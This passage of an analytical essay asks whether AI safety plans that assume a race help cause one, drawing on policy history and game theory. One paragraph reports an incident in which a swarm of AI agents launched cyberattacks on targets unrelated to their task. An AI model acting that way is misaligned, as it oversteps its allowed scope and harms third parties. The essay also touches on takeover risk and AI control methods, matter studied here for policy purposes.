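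In a preface he added when he published the transcript, Shlegeris wrote that his one major regret was his attitude to the risk, which now seemed "way too blasé". He thought there was something like a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He called it totally unacceptable for companies to impose that risk on the world by themselves. He wished he had told the audience at the start that humanity deserved a better plan, and that a developer in Magma's position should put a lot of effort into finding an alternative to deployment.

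He wrote that he had described the plan mainly because he had lost sight of how terrible a 10% to 20% chance was. He used to think the danger was much greater, so these numbers felt low. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people who were far more pessimistic, and had fallen into the role of explaining why a plan might work better than they thought. He realised his mistake mostly by talking to Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies. Plans like his probably wouldn't have met the standards she wanted.

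Shlegeris gave another reason, which bears more directly on the charge of self-fulfilment. As a researcher, he saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in. Keeping them out of dangerous situations was other people's job, so he often didn't think about how unacceptable the situation was. In the table's terms, he had supposed a very dangerous world and come close to accepting it, without ever deciding that it was acceptable. This is only one man's account of himself, but it suggests that an ordinary division of labour can be enough to move someone from supposing a situation to accepting it.

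Shlegeris still thought it worth getting developers to follow a plan at least as good as his, because he expected they would probably do something even riskier. He didn't want everyone to work only on better plans that companies might never adopt. But he had also become more hopeful that companies could be made much more careful, and thought it plausible that people worried about takeover should aim for a total risk of about 1%. One way to get there was to slow down at the end, automating research over a decade rather than the year he had imagined. Another was to find much stronger arguments for an AI system's safety than his proposed tests could provide.

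This part of the story supports the planners, because Shlegeris had spent a lot of time on a bad scenario and still came to think that a better one was achievable. Two colleagues who challenged him seem to have influenced his attitude more than the plan did.

### What a label can settle

If confusion about an author's attitude causes the harm, the obvious remedy is for authors to state their attitude. Members of the AI Futures Project have done this twice, with opposite labels. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of an American company racing a Chinese rival to superhuman AI, with one ending in which the race continues and another in which the Americans slow down. They describe the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. They note in a footnote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation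 in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect. They emphatically deny doing this, and hope that what they depict never happens.

AI Futures Project reversed the label for *AI 2040*, calling the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". More exactly, the authors recommend that governments adopt the plan and predict what would follow if governments did. The website's short description calls the whole work a forecast and recommendation, which is accurate but makes the label a little harder to apply.

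A critic who writes as SE Gyges argued in a long response to *AI 2027* that nearly every important detail was wrong and that the scenario resembled a pitch to OpenAI's investors, though the authors probably meant well. When a defender quoted the scenario's footnote, SE Gyges replied that readers broadly took the scenario as a recommendation, whatever its authors had intended, and as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. The critic cited an interview with the American vice-president, who had read the scenario, and blamed the way the authors told the story for this interpretation. A race with a Chinese company drives most of the plot, and it makes a much stronger impression than a footnote.

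One interview is weak evidence of how people in general read *AI 2027*. Another commenter pointed out that American policymakers had been preoccupied with competition against China for more than a decade before the scenario appeared. Another reader found the two endings rhetorical in the opposite direction, as if the authors were telling people to change their behaviour or end up in the bad one. So at least two readers found different recommendations in a scenario that disclaims making any.

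A label is good evidence of what authors intend, but an assumption can be self-fulfilling whatever they intend. If a respected analyst predicts a run on Merton's bank and adds "I'm not advising anybody to withdraw their money, and I hope they don't", depositors can still act on the prediction. The label on *AI 2027* rules out reading it as a recommendation, but it is still a prediction, and the critics' argument requires only a prediction.

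The *AI 2040* label has the reverse difficulty, because AI Futures Project recommends an international agreement but thinks it unlikely. Its announcement tried to reconcile the two by calling the plan "plausible enough to aim for", which gives people a reason to try without misleading them about the odds. The odds can also change while the advice stays the same. According to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast interview about the plan, the lead guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

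Readers can also miss a label altogether. The preface to the PDF edition of *AI 2027* has neither the disclaimer nor the footnote. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Readers seem to have accepted the label on *AI 2040* more readily, perhaps because "Plan A" already sounds like a proposal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of the earlier scenario, calls it a wish list. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, also present it as a proposal, not a prediction. These writers are sympathetic, however, and a hurried official might read it less carefully.

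A label may not fix what a text comes to mean, even if everyone has read the label. Ball (2018) argues in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future* that on Lewis's theory, what speakers say depends partly on how the conversation continues afterwards. If something similar holds for published scenarios, their authors only partly control what the scenarios mean. If enough people cite *AI 2027* as a reason why America can't pause, it will become part of the case against pausing, and its footnote will make little difference.

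A more useful label might name the option the plan leaves out. "This is only a contingency plan" identifies the kind of document. "I've left out a government slowdown, which I think has a 30% chance and would be much safer" also brings the slowdown back into the conversation, and if Lewis was right, it will be hard to remove. In the opening he wished he had used, Shlegeris would have done something similar by telling developers to look for alternatives before following his plan. Researchers could test the idea quite cheaply by giving one group of readers a plan with such a label and another group the same plan without it, then asking both how likely they think a race is and what they would do about it.

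## How much safety writing changes what powerful people do

Misreading a plan does little harm if the reader has no say over the race, so the charge of self-fulfilment holds only if powerful people read these plans and act differently as a result. Some AI safety writing since 2023 has reached chief executives, legislators and an American vice-president, which gives us several cases to check for this effect.

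A text can influence powerful people to four degrees: they may read it, pick up its vocabulary, cite it when they announce a decision, or make a different decision than they would have if nobody had written it. Website traffic or a remark in an interview is enough to show readership, and a distinctive phrase often shows where vocabulary came from. Citations are easy to find but prove less than they seem to, because people like to cite whatever supports a choice they have already made. A changed decision is the hardest to show because, outside an experiment, the only evidence is dates, acknowledgements and the strength of rival explanations.

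Critics who argue that safety plans written for an AI race help entrench it need to show that the plans changed decisions. However many people read a plan, it can't entrench anything if they all carry on as before. The critics don't need to show that officials cited the plans, since an official can start talking about "the AI race" without remembering where the phrase came from.

### The 2023 pause letter

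In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research.

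No leading company paused. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and in July Musk announced a new AI company of his own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He seems to have been describing OpenAI's schedule rather than complying with the letter, which he complained lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

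Some politicians took more notice of the pause letter. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied with a public letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised to write rules for it into the Act and called for a world summit. But the pause letter probably didn't change the Act much. EU governments had already proposed in December 2022 to bring general-purpose AI under the Act, and legislators would have found ChatGPT's popularity hard to ignore anyway.

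Three years later, Dario Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* while calling for a slowdown himself. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, still thought that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

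Amodei named two developments that had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Neither had happened when the letter came out. His account may be incomplete, since a chief executive may prefer to credit events rather than his critics for changing his mind. Taken at face value, it means that the events of one summer persuaded him more than three years of calls for a pause.

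### How capability thresholds reached the statute book

A much drier idea from the same year had more influence. ARC Evals, a small non-profit led by Beth Barnes, had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities. Her team worked out a scheme in which a developer says in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for existing safeguards. The developer then tests for those abilities and stops if a model develops them before better safeguards are ready.

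Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its responsible scaling policy, on 19 September 2023, and credited ARC Evals with the framework that inspired it. ARC Evals published its own explanation about a week later, so the idea must have reached Anthropic through private conversations and drafts.

| Date | Document | What it did with the idea |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's responsible scaling policy | One company set thresholds and undertook to pause if its safeguards weren't ready |
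| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A rival published its own version |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Another rival did the same |
| May 2024 | Commitments made at a summit in Seoul | Sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish thresholds |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Officials and outside experts turned the practice into guidance on obeying the AI Act |
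| September 2025 | California's SB-53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | A second state adopted similar duties |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with a framework like Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. They say many modelled theirs on Anthropic's, and that the frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. In the EU, though, the influence is mainly on the later code of practice, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before anyone had a responsible scaling policy.

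This is the clearest case of AI safety writing that changed decisions. Anthropic acknowledged the influence, the writing came before the decisions, and later documents copied the structure of earlier ones. California might well have passed some AI law without this writing, but the law's contents would have been different. The policy also changed what Anthropic built. Williams and Freund describe the filters, access controls and tighter security the company has in place to guard against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of the policy, has stressed how much work these took.

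The idea lost some of its force as it spread. California's law requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose the level, and in 2026 Anthropic itself dropped its commitment to pause. The habit of writing a framework spread most easily, probably because a company could adopt one without giving up anything at first.

Anyone who defends race plans by saying that nobody important acts on this kind of writing has to explain the threshold scheme, which also started among a few specialists. It has the same "if C, do X" form as a contingency plan. But C was an ability that a model might turn out to have, and X included stopping, so nobody had to assume that the rest of the world would keep racing.

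### The vice-president who read *AI 2027*

Few pieces of AI safety writing can have had a more powerful reader than *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and the team gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. In May, Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. In *AI #117*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz urged readers to write the essays they had in mind, because someone like Vance might read them. He added that Vance seemed to be really thinking about the subject.

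Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. One critic took this as proof that *AI 2027* had failed completely, since its most important reader still saw a pause mainly as a way of losing to China. A defender replied that getting a vice-president to treat a pause as even conceivable was a huge success for a single piece of writing.

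Vance described AI as a contest before he could have read the scenario. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces that attitude to years of lobbying by technology companies that stood to gain contracts from it. Palantir, a data-analysis company, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, got a $249 million deal in 2022. Under President Biden, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because officials feared that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others for good.

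Officials' fear of AGI makes it harder to say that safety writers played no part in the race. These officials believe something safety writers spent years arguing, and some of them concluded that America had to build AGI first. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* also argued for an American lead. But by the time *AI 2027* appeared, officials in Washington already had many reasons to believe in a race, most of them unrelated to such writing.

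Vance's later statements don't suggest that the scenario changed his mind in either direction. In September 2026, in a clip posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026), he said it felt like "a bit of a trojan horse" when AI companies begged the government to regulate them. Nileena Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) reported that he told Americans not to be scared. At the end of the month, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he dismissed the idea of an AI that seizes nuclear weapons and unleashes killer robots, as in the *Terminator* films. He did warn that the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks. *AI 2027* may have made him more alert to those risks, but the models that existed by then could also explain his concern.

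Vance held roughly the same view of slowing down before and after he read *AI 2027*. Critics would have a strong case if he had strongly favored regulation, read it, and then decided that America had to race.

### *AI 2040* since July 2026

When AI Futures Project released *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026, Axios' *First look* summarized its advice as "slow everything down". Mowshowitz expected that most people who discussed the plan would never read it and would reduce it to a few sentences about slowing AI, making a deal with China and monitoring the world's computing power.

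The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok soon gave him an example. Tabarrok asked whether the best proposal was still to pause and let the experts figure out what to do. He wondered what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from 2026, safe. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that he and his coauthors recommended something else, and asked whether Tabarrok had read it. They want AI to advance quickly to the level of top human experts and then pause while the world adapts. Tabarrok was judging the new plan partly by the old letter. Amodei raised the same question about 2023 in September, though he thought the answer had changed since then.

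Readers at the AI companies disagreed about the plan. Boaz Barak of OpenAI found it very thoughtful and especially liked its push for companies to share more information. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thought people's reactions depended on whether they were more afraid of AIs, companies or governments. According to Mowshowitz, Krier would rather muddle through than have a plan of this kind.

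Other critics concentrated on politics. The writer Ramez Naam accepted that the plan had anti-authoritarian aims but thought its controls on computing were profoundly authoritarian and contrary to the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objected that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

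Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the two sides were really arguing about how fast AI would improve. He suggested they agree in advance on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. This applies the threshold idea to society instead of to the model. Mowshowitz liked the proposal in theory but asked who would make such an agreement, and why anyone would expect it to hold, given how many supposed red lines the industry had already crossed.

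The race planners were among the plan's supporters. Greenblatt co-wrote it, and Shlegeris called it the best summary of the possible plans for preventing a catastrophe. Hobbhahn, who had published his short-timeline plan 18 months earlier, said he first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right, which his brain turned into "therefore unrealistic". He then decided that the problem was just very hard and that this was the best plan available. His first reaction is what critics would expect from someone used to assuming a race, but the assumption evidently didn't stop him from changing his mind.

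Also in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This comes close to the planners' assumption that nobody will stop racing, but the employees cited the pressure as a reason for governments to step in.

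Amodei adopted the employees' phrase within two months and linked to their statement. He used the word "pacing" to call for a slowdown without asking for a pause, and made clear that it didn't mean halting model training. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and named METR, formerly ARC Evals, as an example of a suitable organisation. METR had investigated the attacks by the swarm of agents, and Amodei linked to its findings when he described the attacks.

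It's much harder to say what *AI 2040* contributed. Its writers had talked to experts at the leading companies while working on it, so ideas may have travelled in both directions. The last step of Amodei's plan is for democracies to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments where possible, which sounds like a cautious version of the deal in *AI 2040*. But after Amodei published a second essay in November, Eli Lifland (2026), who also co-wrote the scenario, complained in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it hardly relied on international coordination. The main recommendation from Lifland and his colleagues is that companies pause AI research as soon as possible and governments negotiate with China. Amodei had moved towards slowing down, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

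In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders arguing that it would be irresponsible to let companies go on if their own leaders admit that they are losing control. The bill looks more like the full shutdown that *AI 2040* calls Plan S than like Plan A, which it recommends. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a LessWrong user asked whether there was a Plan A bill he could ask his representatives to support. Another participant in the discussion thought that political momentum favoured Plan S. In the same week as the Sanders bill, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

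None of this would have surprised the authors much. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Astral Codex Ten explains the thinking with the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. If *AI 2040* is supposed to work that way, we can't conclude much from its first five months.

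### Experiments with mayors and cities

Economists have directly measured how much research changes what governments do for ordinary policies. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In the other, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

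DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 American cities that had worked with a specialist team to run 73 randomised trials of changes to the way they wrote to residents. The cities had local evidence that they had helped to produce, but they adopted the tested version only 27% of the time. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter or message. If it had, it kept the improvement in about 67% of cases, compared with 12% when the trial had introduced something new.

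The Brazilian result is probably close to the largest effect that a piece of advice can have. The mayors heard about a cheap measure with good evidence behind it, and they could send the letters without falling behind neighbouring towns. A forum post about AI may never reach a senior official. If it does, it has none of these advantages, and its recommendations are far more expensive. The ten-point rise in belief assumed earlier therefore looks optimistic for powerful readers with settled views.

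AI company staff could be easier to influence than a mayor, because many of them read the forums by choice and know the writers personally. The two experiments also tested whether officials follow advice. They didn't measure whether readers absorb an assumption that nobody asked them to adopt, which is what critics of race plans worry about.

The American finding fits the history of AI policy fairly well. Companies were already testing their models before release when the threshold scheme was introduced, so they could add it to their existing practice. Complying with the pause letter would have meant suspending their main business. Plans for a race have the same advantage as the threshold scheme, because they are designed around measures that a hurried company can add without changing course. If companies respond as cities did, they will find these measures much easier to accept than a pause.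 But accepting them doesn't make a race more likely if the company was going to race anyway.

### Where the plans for a race fit in

The writing with the clearest effects came from people who already worked with or for the companies. ARC Evals developed its scheme while testing the companies' models, METR investigated an incident that a chief executive wanted to explain, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were employees. The pause letter and *AI 2027* had far larger audiences but much less visible effect. Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan, Shlegeris's ten employees and Greenblatt's scale don't figure in any of the decisions described here.

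Part of the race planners' work has been adopted in a plan for governments that aren't in a hurry. Redwood developed many of its methods, known as AI control, for companies that can't be sure whether their AIs are trustworthy. They include checks like those Shlegeris described in his talk about Magma. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* relies on control to keep its expert-level AIs safe during the long pause. People can evidently use methods that suited a company in a hurry without assuming a reckless race.

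Minimal plans for a race may still have had effects that outsiders can't see. They are mostly advice for safety staff, and a company that followed one would have little reason to announce that it was preparing to get by on the minimum. The threshold scheme had also reached Anthropic before ARC Evals explained it in public, and Hobbhahn, Shlegeris and Greenblatt write for people in jobs much like those of the people Barnes dealt with. Presidents and chief executives seem to have started believing in a race for other reasons, so any influence these plans have is more likely to be on what safety staff think they can ask for. Critics could learn more about this influence by asking staff which requests they have stopped making than by searching politicians' speeches for quotations.

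## When expecting a race is enough to cause one

Suppose the safety staff at an AI company ask for six extra months of testing, and the chief executive refuses because a competitor would use the time to get ahead. If the chief executive would have agreed had the competitor seemed more patient, then whatever made the competitor look impatient helped cause the refusal. If the chief executive would have refused anyway, then what people wrote about the competitor didn't affect the decision. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can help distinguish these cases.

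### Two games that look alike

Two hypothetical AI companies, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing before knowing the other's choice. The numbers measure how much each company values the result.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, it does better by holding back too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If A is sure that B will race, it does better by racing, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both companies hold back and one in which both race, and both companies prefer the first.

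Usually A won't be sure whether B will race. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to it. On average, restraint is then worth 4(1 − *q*) to A, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*. Racing is therefore better for A when 3 − *q* > 4 − 4*q*, which means *q* > 1/3.

A company with no idea what its rival will do might put *q* at one half, and it would race. A might also race without thinking that B is aggressive, just because it suspects that B has doubts about A.

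Suppose B was going to hold back, but A reads a warning that raises *q* from 25% to 40%, so A races. B sees this and races too, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4. A can then cite B's behaviour as proof that the warning was accurate, which Merton called a "reign of error".

This chain breaks if racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 3*q*, while restraint is still worth 4 − 4*q*. Racing is better by 1 + *q*, so A does better by racing whatever it believes. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but neither will choose restraint, and a plan that raised *q* from 10% to 90% would not change A's choice.

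The objection that a plan entrenches a race by making people expect one therefore applies only if AI is more like the first game. Even then, the plan has to move someone across the threshold, because the response function described earlier is steep around one third and flat elsewhere. Raising *q* from 60% to 90% only makes a company more confident in a decision it had already made.

The prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless than this makes it sound, because companies and governments deal with each other repeatedly. If A expects that racing today will make B race for years afterwards, A may hold back, so its beliefs about B matter again. Writing can also change the payoffs. Someone who convinces a government that the first country to build powerful AI will dominate all the others has raised the reward for racing, perhaps from 3 to 5. That could cause a race without making anyone more pessimistic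 about their rivals.

### Which game the AI companies are playing

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. This is the right question to ask, because a company that knew its rivals had stopped would also stop in an assurance game but would keep going in a prisoner's dilemma. The answers fit an assurance game, but a chief executive in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to give them too. Amodei also said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

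*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with that exchange and models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further research, each firm continues its research regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

They then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay, and can't be sure that the rival isn't a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. If trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable, so a loss of trust could do the most damage there. Quicker detection doesn't always help in this middle range, because it can tempt each firm to wait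 for the other to stop first.

A second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. In this model, only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. Expectations could therefore matter only at intermediate risk. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

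*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a University of Chicago model in which firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Asked why, Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago News, "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

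In a simplified example with invented numbers, winning is worth 10, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe subtracts 100 from every firm's payoff. The chance of catastrophe is 20%, whoever builds AGI.

- If nobody builds it, each firm gets 0.
- A firm that builds it alone can expect −12, which is 80% of 10 minus 20% of 100.
- A firm that stays out while its rival builds it can expect −20.
- If both race, with equal chances of winning, each can expect −16.

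Each firm does better by staying out if the other stays out (0 rather than −12), and by racing if the other races (−16 rather than −20). This is an assurance game, and racing becomes the better choice when a firm thinks the chance that its rival races is above 75%. Because the value of AGI is negative, the firms have a reason to stop if they can trust each other.

In the full Chicago model, firms choose how much to spend on speed and safety instead of simply racing or stopping. With few enough firms, AGI has a positive expected value, so a firm might want to build it even if all the others gave up. Expectations could still affect how carefully it built AGI. If one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. On this model, critics have a stronger case for saying that gloomy expectations speed up a race than for saying that they determine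 whether one happens.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, calculates how risky a race must be to change from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. It assumes that two sides are equally likely to win, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that the winner may lose control of its AI, which would be a disaster for everybody. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of losing control is below 10% and an assurance game when it is above. If the disaster is 99 times as bad, the change happens at 1%.

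That makes an agreement possible in principle, but the two sides may still have to trust each other a great deal. The same payoffs show how suspicious one side has to be before racing becomes its better choice:

| Chance that the winner loses control | Racing pays if the chance that the rival races is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | No threshold: racing always pays |
| 10% | 0% |
| 15% | 37% |
| 20% | 56% |
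| 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 89% |

Under the nine-to-one ratio, the slightest doubt about the rival justifies racing when the risk is 10%. When the risk is 50%, a side should hold back unless it is almost certain that the other will race. So a gloomy plan most easily tips people into a race if they think AI is only moderately dangerous.

Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the risk as the decision-makers see it. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to cure ageing may believe that winning quickly would let them live more or less forever instead of dying. Winning could be worth so much to that leader that the game is still a prisoner's dilemma at risks that would horrify most people.

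One such leader could be enough to start a race. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players choosing how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology that they will use against one another. In the model, the preferences of the most reckless player alone determine which levels of restriction can last, so it is very important not to misjudge who that player is.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of the prize for coming first. In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Removing the prize before making any other change eliminates more than nine tenths of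 that difference in risk. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not as much.

These results favour the defenders of race plans by suggesting that companies race mainly for the prize and would respond only weakly to one another's restraint. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from AI Futures Project, then made the prize strong enough for labs to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain such a race, but not that it is that strong.

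I don't think any of this settles which game the companies are in. They may not all be in the same one, and a company could move from one to the other as its estimate of the danger changes.

### What *Situational Awareness* assumed about China

Governments face the same choice. The best-known argument that America has to race against China comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He made it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024.

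Aschenbrenner argued that America should assume it would face "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", but he didn't claim that China was already racing to build superintelligence. He thought its best models were at most comparable with those of second-tier American labs, and he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party recognized AGI's importance. He expected it to do so because he thought nobody could miss the leaps in ability and the vast sums of money involved.

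He thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its technology. Huawei's AI chips seemed to be only two or three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably power enormous data centres. Security at American labs was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or a finished model.

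Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would be too tempted to break out, and too afraid that the other would, for the treaty to hold. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on his view that superintelligence would give the leader a decisive military advantage.

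He was also afraid of a close race. If America led by only two months, he expected it to rush ahead with no margin for safety. If it led by two years, it could "cash in" part of its lead to make its AI safe, then offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. He therefore wanted America to race now so that it would have time to slow down later. This plan works only if racing widens America's lead. If it makes China race harder, America could end up in the close race he feared.

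Aschenbrenner predicted a race and wrote that the United States "must win", so readers who took this as both a forecast and a recommendation understood him correctly. Minimal safety plans don't go nearly as far. Hobbhahn's only assumed that there would be a race.

Some critics called the essay performative, meaning it helped create the dangerous world it seemed to describe. They drew on securitisation theory, which studies how people turn an issue into a matter of national survival. Someone with authority declares a threat, and if the audience agrees, the government can take extraordinary measures that it couldn't otherwise justify. The critics objected that Aschenbrenner had cast China as the main threat and the United States as the thing to protect. Slowing down would look like self-defence if superintelligence were the main threat, but this framing makes it look more like surrender.

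This objection is partly about emphasis, since Aschenbrenner also warned at length about self-destruction and losing control of AI. But it shows how the essay could encourage a race even if China's behaviour never changes, because a reader who sees the contest as a struggle for national survival will value winning it much more.

The commentator Richard Hanania also worried that the essay might itself make China focus on AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this concern with Aschenbrenner, who acknowledged a difficult trade-off and said he hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him.

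Hanania thought that they would, but that this wouldn't help. If American policymakers came to treat AI as primarily a national security question, Chinese officials would probably copy them. He argued that governments often imitate their peers instead of working out what would serve their goals. As evidence, he pointed to genetic engineering, which some enthusiasts had expected China to use to seek world domination. China instead imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies, for three years after an outcry among Western ethicists.

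Aschenbrenner's short timelines strengthen this objection. If superintelligence was two or three years away, China had very little time to notice and start a crash programme, so America had a lot to gain from not alerting it. Hanania suggested improving security at the labs as quietly as possible. But China might notice anyway, as Aschenbrenner expected, and a government that had kept quiet would then have less public support for whatever it needed to do.

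### From the essay to a Manhattan Project

The essay quickly reached readers in Washington. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) summarised it for a general audience the month it came out, including Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence would become America's most important defence project.

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the report made 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told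 Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

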